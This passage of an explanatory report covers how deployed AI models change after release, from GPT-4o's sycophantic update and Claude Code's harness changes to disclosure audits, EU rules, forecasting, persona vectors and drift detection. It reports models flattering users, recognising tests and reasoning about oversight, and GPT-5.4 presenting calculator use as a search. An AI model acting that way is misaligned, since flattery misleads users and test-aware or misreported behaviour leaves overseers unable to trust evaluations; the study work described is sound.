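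The explanation lies in how OpenAI trains its updates. Post-training makes high-scoring replies more likely, and the score combines several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. In simplified form,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where each r is a signal and each w is its weight. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

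An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply has the higher combined score, 0.77 to 0.63. If it has 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, even though the primary signal still favours honesty.

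OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI published no experiment separating their effects. It also did not publish sycophancy rates from before and after the update, so the report shows that sycophancy increased but not by how much.

**Why testing missed it.** OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared prompts before release, generally looked good, but none of those used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The company also ran *A/B tests*, which give a small share of users the new model and compare their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the update. But the tests relied on thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, much the same kind of evidence as the new reward signal used in training. If people enjoy flattery,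 a flattering model will do well in both training and A/B tests, so the A/B tests weren't an independent check.

Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable numbers and launched, which it later called the wrong decision. The testers had noticed something important, but this is one case, known only because the launch went badly. We can't tell how reliable a warning such unease is without knowing how often testers feel it about updates that turn out well.

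By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a matter of judgement and A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before deployment and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations. A later audit would have to establish whether it has kept these promises.

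### Three changes to Claude Code

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the harness, the software around the model.

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
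| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The incident did not affect developers who used the same models directly through Anthropic's API, the interface for connecting other software to a model. It is therefore a clear example of a model's behaviour changing while its name stays the same.

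Anthropic chose **the lower effort setting** deliberately, because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was slightly less intelligent and much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained the change in a message inside the product. Anthropic knew about the loss of intelligence from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind. Most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see.

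The deletion bug came from an attempt to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to discard the model's old reasoning once, but it did so at every turn for the rest of the session. The model had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it seemed forgetful and repetitive to users. Code reviews, automated tests and staff's own use of the product did not catch the bug. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder for Anthropic to reproduce. One of them, a change to how the program displayed reasoning, suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers needed over a week to confirm the cause.

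The brevity instruction limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in its final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing showed no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The original tests were too narrow to detect a loss of that size.

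Each change affected different sessions on a different schedule. The deletion bug did not affect users who never left a session idle, and the lower default did not affect those who had chosen high effort. None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, so the assistant could have seemed to recover and then get worse again. Anthropic says the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

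Suppose 20% of sessions normally go badly, and a bug affects one session in ten, raising the rate in those sessions to 30%. The overall rate rises only to 21%. To have a good chance of detecting that rise, engineers would need about 25,000 sessions from before the bug appeared and as many from after. If they knew which sessions the bug affected, about 300 of those and 300 from before would be enough. Individual users are also unlikely to notice the bug, because each sees only a few sessions, and three bad ones in ten aren't surprising when two are normal.

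Detailed records can help reveal changes in a system's behaviour. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo of 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude Code had shifted from researching before editing towards editing first. InfoQ notes that these symptoms fit the causes Anthropic identified, although Anthropic's report doesn't confirm all her claims.

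Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public version, to test every change to the system prompt on each model and to release risky changes gradually. These measures address the specific gaps in its testing, but they would help less with a fault that appears only in an unusual combination of circumstances, as the deletion bug did.

### The Silent Updates audit

Both companies published reports because many users had complained. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what providers disclose routinely. They audited nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts that run mostly other companies' models, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI.

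The main scorecard has 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, on topics such as version names, change records and whether safety tests can be linked to the model on offer. One person scored the companies from public documents and ordinary API responses. The co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but didn't score the companies independently.

Abraham and Bucknall took each provider's latest safety report and tried to connect it to a model that customers can use. They checked whether the report named the exact version tested, whether that version was still available and whether the report described the tests well enough for someone to repeat them. No provider met all the conditions for a complete link. The study didn't run behavioural tests to see whether models had changed.

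| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated names | 9 of 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 of 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a version that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Flags safety-relevant changes in release notes | 2 of 9 |
| Names the exact version that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the model served is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

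Scores averaged 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum, and ranged from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. Release notes covered new models and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only three or four providers documented such changes (the paper gives both figures). None of the seven providers with a consumer chatbot disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot was running.

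OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model, gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Developers can select a version called "gpt-5-2025-08-07", but the card doesn't specify which dated version produced the results.

These figures measure disclosure, so they can't show how often silent updates happen. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to a series of different models over 19 months, but DeepSeek recorded ten releases in its public notes, so this example, one of the paper's main ones, doesn't meet the paper's own definition of silent. It does show that people who don't read the notes can miss a change of model when the name stays the same. The zero in the last row also reflects a demanding standard, since a provider that honestly serves the version it tested would still fail if outsiders couldn't verify this.

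Outsiders could test the models themselves, but Abraham and Bucknall count six providers whose terms restrict this. Of these, only Cohere's terms explicitly mention benchmarking. The other five prohibit building competing products, and it is unclear whether that covers independent research.

### What a pinned version guarantees

A developer who wants a model to stay the same can select a pinned version instead of an *alias*, a name such as "gpt-5" that the provider can redirect to a newer model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Google says its automatically updated aliases always point to the latest stable model, and Anthropic says its aliases "update over time". Only two of the nine providers publish a central list of which version each alias currently refers to.

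A model's name doesn't always show whether it is pinned. The study uses "claude-sonnet-4-6" as an example of an alias in one passage, but in another it says that Anthropic's undated names are fixed versions from the 4.6 generation onwards. A developer has to check the provider's documentation.

Pinning should keep the model's weights the same, which removes one source of change in P(behaviour | context). It leaves several others:

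- **Chance.** The model can still give different answers to the same prompt because of sampling and server load.
- **The harness.** The provider or the app's developer can change the system prompt, safety filters, memory or search tools. The Claude Code changes were of this kind.
- **The host.** Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs an open OpenAI model, while Groq runs the same model at a precision it doesn't disclose.
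- **Withdrawal.** Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, though AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September.

Outsiders also can't fully check a provider's promise that a pinned version will stay the same. Replicate, a model host, has the strongest version label in the audit. It identifies each deployment by a *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents. Any change to the contents produces a different code, so an evaluator can record exactly which deployment they tested and return to it later. More precise labelling is therefore technically possible, at least for models that a company is willing to package this way.

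Most people who use a chatbot for advice or company can't pin a model version as developers can. But pinning can also preserve a fault. Someone pinned to the GPT-4o update of 25 April would have kept the sycophantic model after everyone else went back to the earlier version. A hospital that pins a model therefore needs a way to learn about faults discovered later, and a tested replacement.

### What the law requires

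The European Union's AI Act has the most direct rules on consistency, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must design these systems to reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions. If a system continues to learn after sale, they must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later behaviour.

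The duty doesn't require a system to give the same answer every time. The European Commission's *Recital 74* page explains that the standard depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The duty covers accuracy and robustness, not warmth or tone, so a companion could change its personality completely without obviously breaching it.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, including those on medical devices.

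The duty to monitor systems after sale is in a different part of the Act, Article 72, which the Omnibus didn't postpone. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as applying since 2 August 2026 to systems covered by Section A of Annex I. Its practical effect is uncertain because the Omnibus did postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. According to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), the Commission's guidance on monitoring plans isn't due until September 2027.

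A high-risk system already on the market when the new requirements start to apply is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and then it must comply in full. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption gives providers a reason to leave old systems unchanged, or to argue that a change is minor. It isn't obvious whether a new system prompt would count as a significant design change. Abraham and Bucknall criticise AI rules more generally for relying on terms such as "material change" without setting clear behavioural thresholds.

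Medical-device regulators have an older approach to the same problem. The US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the software changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. It can then make those changes without a new application, but significant changes outside the plan may need a fresh review.

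Such a plan works better for a program with one measurable task, such as finding tumours in scans, than for a general language model, because retraining a language model can alter thousands of behaviours that nobody listed in advance. A manufacturer that builds a device on another company's model would also need notice of that company's updates. General chatbots that aren't regulated as medical devices fall outside this system, even if people ask them about symptoms.

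### Rapid fixes and advance notice

Developers have a strong argument for being able to change a model without warning. OpenAI reduced the harm from GPT-4o's sycophancy by editing the system prompt within hours, and a compulsory notice period would have left hundreds of millions of people with the faulty model for longer. Disclosure rules also cost money to follow and expose companies to more audits. Users would probably stop reading notices if every small adjustment required one.

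Users need to know about changes because an update can break a working prompt or routine even if the model's abilities are intact. When software reads the model's output automatically, nobody may notice the problem for some time. One user quoted by InfoQ said that in automated work, a drop in quality goes unnoticed until "3 tasks downstream". Another objected that Anthropic had changed the system prompt after publishing test results obtained with an older one. Without a record of changes, users also can't tell whether the model has changed or they have just had a run of bad luck. Companion users have a further reason to want warning, because they may experience an update as a loss.

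The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a provider can fix an urgent fault and disclose the change immediately afterwards. Abraham and Bucknall propose rules that would allow this. Providers would have a fixed period in which to log changes to components such as the system prompt, safety filters or computing budget. A measurable shift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a large change in capability or refusals would require new safety tests.

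A public log would have helped the users who complained about Claude Code. They could have matched an entry for 16 April about shorter replies to the day their results got worse. A log would have helped less with GPT-4o. An entry could have mentioned the new reward signal, but OpenAI didn't realise what the signal had done, and a test for behavioural change would have detected it only if it covered sycophancy. Companies could also train models to do well on a fixed set of tests while their behaviour changed in ways the tests didn't cover.

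Telling users about a change may not be enough either. Anthropic told users that it had lowered the default effort setting, and they could change it back at any time, but most stayed on the default until the company reversed the change.

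## Forecasting and monitoring behaviour after release

A provider can only announce changes it knows about. OpenAI, for example, didn't know before release how sycophantic its April 2025 update to GPT-4o would be. Developers therefore try to forecast how a model will behave once millions of people are using it. Customers and outside researchers, who usually can't examine the model's internals, try to detect changes from its output.

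### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

If a harmful behaviour occurs once in a million replies, a test of 1,000 replies will almost certainly miss it. But a service that sends a billion replies a day would produce it about 1,000 times in that day. Jones, Tong and colleagues developed a way to forecast such behaviour from a test in which it never occurs (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

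The researchers start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the model's reply will show the behaviour. Two queries can both get harmless replies in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a billion. The researchers calculated some of these probabilities directly from the model's token probabilities and estimated others by sampling many replies.

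Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. It is roughly what to expect from the worst of n queries. Jones and colleagues found that for large n it approximately follows a power law:

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

The researchers estimate the curve's constants, C and k, from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test, then extend the curve to larger n. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q by the same factor, where Q is the elicitation probability of the worst of n queries. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 queries produces it once in 1,000 attempts. In base 10, −log Q has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3, so the next two values are 2.25 and about 1.69. The worst of 10,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 180 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about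 once in 49.

The researchers tested this on Claude models with queries that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from the worst of up to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale), so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even an error that large could be a small absolute difference. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

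In another experiment, closer to ordinary use, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts for assistants in areas such as sales and medicine. They then measured how likely each prompt made the same model to choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in a multiple-choice question. Their forecasts of the highest probability any prompt would produce were off by 0.05 on average. The error was 0.14 on the questions where a developer most needs a forecast, those where no prompt in the test set had made the misaligned answer the likelier one.

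All of these forecasts assume that users will send the same mix of queries as the test contained. This assumption can fail for rare prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) gives the example of prompts so rare that a test of a million would probably include none, while a deployment of ten billion would include about a hundred. A forecast from the test will then tend to be too low. The paper proposes training models so that small samples predict their worst behaviour more accurately, but a test still can't measure the effect of a kind of input it doesn't contain.

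Estimating the probabilities can also take a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked its top-scoring token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful reply. Qwen 2.5 7B also scored 1.6% on the single-reply test, but 63.9% after repeated sampling, so the single-reply test did not show the difference between the two models.

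Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples by changing a model's activations to make harmful replies common, then correcting for the change. They estimate the original model's probability of a harmful reply as

(1/k) Σᵢ [p(yᵢ) / q(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is one of k replies from the altered model, p and q are its probabilities under the original and altered models, and h is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. A harmful reply that the altered model gives 1,000 times as often as the original does counts as a thousandth of a reply. This method, *importance sampling*, matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's internals. The researchers also found that ordinary rewording could change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be of little use for judging the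 risk to people who phrase the request differently.

### Persona vectors

Counting harmful replies shows how often a model misbehaves, but developers would also like to know which training data will make it worse. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to predict this for individual traits. A developer supplies a trait, such as sycophancy, with a short description. Software then writes prompts that draw out the trait and prompts that draw out its opposite, and compares the model's activations in the two sets of replies. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the persona vector is the difference between the two averages:

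v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations without it)

The Assistant Axis is also a difference of averages, but it measures how far a model has moved from its default character as a whole, whereas a persona vector measures movement towards one named trait.

Anthropic tested whether these vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the activations of two small open models. Adding the sycophancy vector made a model flatter users, and adding the hallucination vector made it invent facts. Activity along a vector also rose before the model began a reply showing the trait, so software could in principle warn of the trait before the user sees any text.

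The researchers flagged training data by calculating a *projection difference* for each example, which estimates how much training on it would strengthen the trait. They scored a large public collection of real conversations with chatbots, then trained models on the highest-scoring examples, the lowest-scoring examples or a random selection. Compared with random examples, high-scoring ones strengthened the trait and low-scoring ones usually weakened it. This held even after another language model had removed every example that openly showed the trait.

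Some of the flagged examples looked harmless. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and replies to vague questions encouraged hallucination. A developer who trains a companion model on romantic conversations to make it more affectionate could also make it more sycophantic, even if none of the replies are obviously flattering.

The researchers also tested ways to reverse or prevent a shift. Suppressing a vector after training reversed the change in personality but made the model less capable. Adding the unwanted vector *during* training worked better, with little or no loss of ability. According to Anthropic, this works because training no longer has to change the model's personality to fit the data when the added vector already supplies the change.

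The evidence comes from two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and mainly from three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The method detects only traits that someone has defined, so a developer tracking sycophancy could miss a companion becoming colder.

### Tests that models recognise

Forecasts from tests are less useful if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently. Needham and colleagues (2025) reported that language models often detect when they are being evaluated. The OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in GPT-5.2.

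| Measure | Conventional tests | Real ChatGPT conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 classified the conversation as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Reasoning considered how it was being overseen | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The first row shows how well the model could identify tests when asked directly and given the whole conversation. Many of the tests were easy to spot because they used exam-style questions or asked for a file with a telltale name. The near-100% figures don't show that the tests were invalid, because a model can identify a test and still answer as it would elsewhere. The other two rows are more worrying because they describe reasoning that the model produced without being asked about tests. In alignment tests, the researchers' graders also judged more often that such reasoning had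 affected the model's decisions.

Many of the advice studies used formats that a model could easily recognise as a test. The ChatGPT Health prompts, for example, required a single letter from A to D. Nobody has shown that this format made the service more or less cautious, but a developer can't assume that a model will be as cautious with a worried person's message as it was in such a test.

Williams and colleagues address this problem by taking real conversations that users had with an earlier model, cutting each one off after a user's message and having the new model write the next reply. Graders then count how many of the replies contain misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

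OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4 and compared the forecasts with the actual rates after release. The researchers fixed the forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated their software after the model came out. Across three model releases, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour that occurred 10 times in 100,000 replies would typically have had a forecast of about 7 or 15.

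For GPT-5.4, though, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as in the previous model. It did beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where a forecast is most useful. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between their test software and the real product, which is another example of the harness affecting behaviour.

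The simulation also can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) cites this limit as a reason to develop separate methods for rare events. Because the new model writes only one reply per conversation, the simulation can't show how a long companion conversation would have developed if the new model had written every reply.

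### Detecting a changed model from outside

Customers can check whether the model they are paying for has changed, even without access to the provider's private conversations. Comparing replies is inefficient because each reply shows only which tokens the model happened to draw. Some APIs also return *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave its most likely tokens. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses these to detect much smaller changes than comparing replies can.

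Their software sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log-probabilities. It does this N times in each of two periods. Because of rounding and server load, the numbers vary slightly even if nobody has changed the model, so the software needs a statistical test. For each token i, it calculates the average log-probability in each period, āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾, and then the average difference across all m tokens:

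S = (1/m) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

If two tokens averaged −0.50 and −1.20 in the first period and −0.53 and −1.10 in the second, S would be (0.03 + 0.10)/2, or 0.065. To test whether this is unusual, the software pools the records from both periods, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates S. If the model hasn't changed, the S from the real split should be typical of those from the random splits. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.065, the p-value is 0.003, which is good evidence of a change.

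The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. A detection score of 0.5 below is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. The cost is for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What it compares | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Short benchmark | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
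| Model equality testing | Text of replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two scores overlap, so the clearest advantage of log-probability tracking over the benchmark is its lower cost. It was also much more sensitive to most kinds of small change, and could detect a single step of fine-tuning on one conversation. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a lightweight kind of fine-tuning that changes the weights far less.

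Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (each one model as offered by one provider) every hour for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models, whose published weights might lead customers to expect stability. They couldn't confirm the changes. Two of the providers they contacted said they couldn't share details, and one of these added that it makes changes regularly.

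The researchers detected no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which is encouraging for customers who rely on them. But they observed those endpoints for a combined total of only 6.9 years, so each endpoint could still plausibly undergo a detectable change every two or three years. They also set a high threshold to avoid false alarms, so they may have missed small changes.

The main obstacle is access to log-probabilities. Of the 710 endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers' models, only 164 (23%) returned them. Providers can also make the checks harder. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, which ruled out one-token requests there.

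*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative that needs only the text of the reply. It uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice. Suppose an update raises the score of one of these tokens by 0.02. At temperature 1, that token's share of the replies rises from 50% to only 50.5%, which is very hard to detect. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 88%. With an ordinary prompt at low temperature, the top token is so far ahead that a small change has no visible effect.

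The software finds border inputs by sending many random prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeping those that get more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial endpoints tested. The software records how often each answer occurs, then repeats the prompts later and compares the frequencies. The researchers tried it on 131 endpoints from 34 providers. It was about as accurate as methods that use log-probabilities and cost a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method.

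### Whether a detected change matters

A test that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also detect changes that no user would notice. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably only a change in how the software converted tokens into text, since the probabilities stayed the same. Moving the model to new graphics chips could also trigger an alarm. Neither method identifies the cause of a change or shows whether the model's advice about chest pain has become less careful.

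The more dangerous problem is that these checks can miss changes in behaviour. A provider could add a safety filter that acts only on messages about suicide, or change how a companion retrieves its memories, without affecting the reply to a one-token prompt such as "x". The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle, so a fresh one-token request would not have triggered it. The checks also run through APIs, so they don't cover the system prompts and memory in the apps that most people use when they turn to a model for company.

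The two kinds of test are therefore most useful together. A cheap check can run every hour and, when it detects a change, trigger a more expensive test of the behaviour that users depend on. The expensive test should also run on a regular schedule, because the cheap check can miss changes.

### Regression tests and the drift statistic

Software engineers use *regression tests* to check that an update hasn't broken anything that worked before. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) adapts them for companies that build products on someone else's model. The company first writes a contract stating what the model must do. In the paper's example of a coding assistant, over 95% of database code must pass its tests, all structured output must be in the right format, and no code may violate security rules. Separate sets of prompts test each requirement, so that the company can see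 a loss in one area even if another improves. A release gate then blocks the new version until someone has reviewed any failure.

A clinic could write a similar contract for a health assistant. It might require the assistant to give emergency advice in every case of sudden, severe headache and allow harmful replies in no more than 2% of other cases. The developer of a companion model could require it to remember a user's bereavement and refuse to encourage isolation.

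Chishti and colleagues tried their approach by hand on 25 coding prompts, with three to five runs each, across seven Claude models. Database and authentication code stayed fairly stable between models, while structured output changed more. A database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the researchers take as a sign of an unannounced infrastructure change. Chance explains the result at least as well, since even five passes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know how many runs are enough.

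Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose a simple measure of how much an update changes a system's decisions:

D = P[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here gₜ(x) is the outcome that version t produces for request x, such as answering, declining to answer or passing the case to a person. D is the probability that two consecutive versions produce different outcomes for the same request. If 60 of 1,000 requests get a different outcome after an update, D is 6%. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on a fixed set of requests, to compare versions, and on a fresh set, to look for problems the fixed set doesn't cover.

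A high D may reflect better outcomes, and a model with a D of zero could answer the same requests as before but give worse advice. Abbas and colleagues therefore recommend scoring the answers' correctness as well.

In the earlier cough example, chance alone would give an unchanged model a D of 18%. An evaluator should therefore run the old version twice to measure this background rate before judging the new one.

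### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an update has doubled the rate of harmful replies from 2% to 4%. The developer accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of this size (80% *power*). If p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, the number of cases needed for each version is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

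The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, n is about 1,140. The developer would expect about 23 harmful replies from the old version and 46 from the new one. With a suite of 25 prompts, the developer would expect one harmful reply or none from either version.

The 1,140 cases must be independent. Running 114 cases ten times each gives the same number of replies but less information, because a case that goes wrong once is likely to go wrong again. If the correlation between repeated runs of a case is 0.5, the developer would need about 6,300 replies, from 630 cases run ten times each. Testing both versions on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed. If every case that went wrong before the update still goes wrong after it, about 390 cases would be enough, but an update that fixes some failures and introduces others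 removes most of this advantage.

Rarer harms need far larger tests. Detecting a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 takes about 235,000 cases per version, so developers use forecasting methods for the most serious failures. Testing many behaviours also increases false alarms. If developers test ten unrelated behaviours before release, each at the 5% significance level, a harmless update has a 40% chance of failing at least one test.

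### What developers monitor and what outsiders can't check

After a release, Williams and colleagues run the same graders on real conversations. Their study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. The sample includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes temporary chats, business accounts, API use and conversations with attached files. People who discuss their health or relationships may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat, so the measured rates may not apply to them.

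In these results, the rate of the typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's deployment than between one model and the next, although the largest changes came with new models. Some of the variation came from changes in what users asked, and some from updates to the system prompt and other adjustments that OpenAI made during deployment.

OpenAI also looks for problems that nobody has defined in advance. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to detect misbehaviour from users' responses. This could work well when a user notices a false claim and objects. It will probably do worse with sycophancy, because people who enjoy flattery have no reason to complain.

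Monitoring can miss failures that it doesn't measure. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. By Bajaj's own classification, the monitoring in place gave no warning of 53% of 36 public AI incidents. This is weak evidence of how common such failures are, because the sample is small and includes only incidents that became public.

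Outside researchers can't repeat OpenAI's measurements because the conversations are private, and for some behaviours the graders also read reasoning that the company doesn't release. OpenAI tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Simulations based on 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat simulations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time; guessing would be right 50% of the time. This accuracy is enough for a rough comparison, but not for detecting a modest change after an update.

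Only OpenAI could calculate those errors, because only OpenAI knows the true rates. WildChat's conversations also came from ChatGPT users, so the dataset may work less well for other companies' models. Outsiders can show that an endpoint has changed, or that a model fails a particular test more often than before, but they have to rely on the provider's figures to learn how often the model gives harmful advice to real users.

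## What happens to companion users when the model changes

Companion users may suspect a change before any monitoring software detects one. Someone who chats with the same companion every evening knows how it usually greets them and responds to bad news, so they can notice a different tone within a few messages. Researchers use the term *identity discontinuity* for a user's perception that the companion is no longer the same one after an update. The strength of a user's reaction may not match the size of the change to the model, since a small change may feel like a bereavement while a large one goes unnoticed.

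### Replika in 2023 and ChatGPT in 2025

Replika is an app that offers an AI friend or partner. In early 2023, subscribers could have erotic roleplay with their companions. On 3 February, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company then removed the feature worldwide without warning users. Companions that had responded to flirting now replied "let's change the subject". *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that forum moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, the company let people who had joined before February restore their old companion.

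In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which it had advertised in advance, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had earlier withdrawn GPT-4o's April update because it flattered users too much. Users reportedly found GPT-5 colder and less sycophantic than GPT-4o. Many protested, and the company restored access to GPT-4o for a time.

*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of both updates by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. They classified 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about the two products, from the 30 days before and after each update.

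| Measure | Replika | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about loss that also mentioned mental health | about 20% | about 15% |

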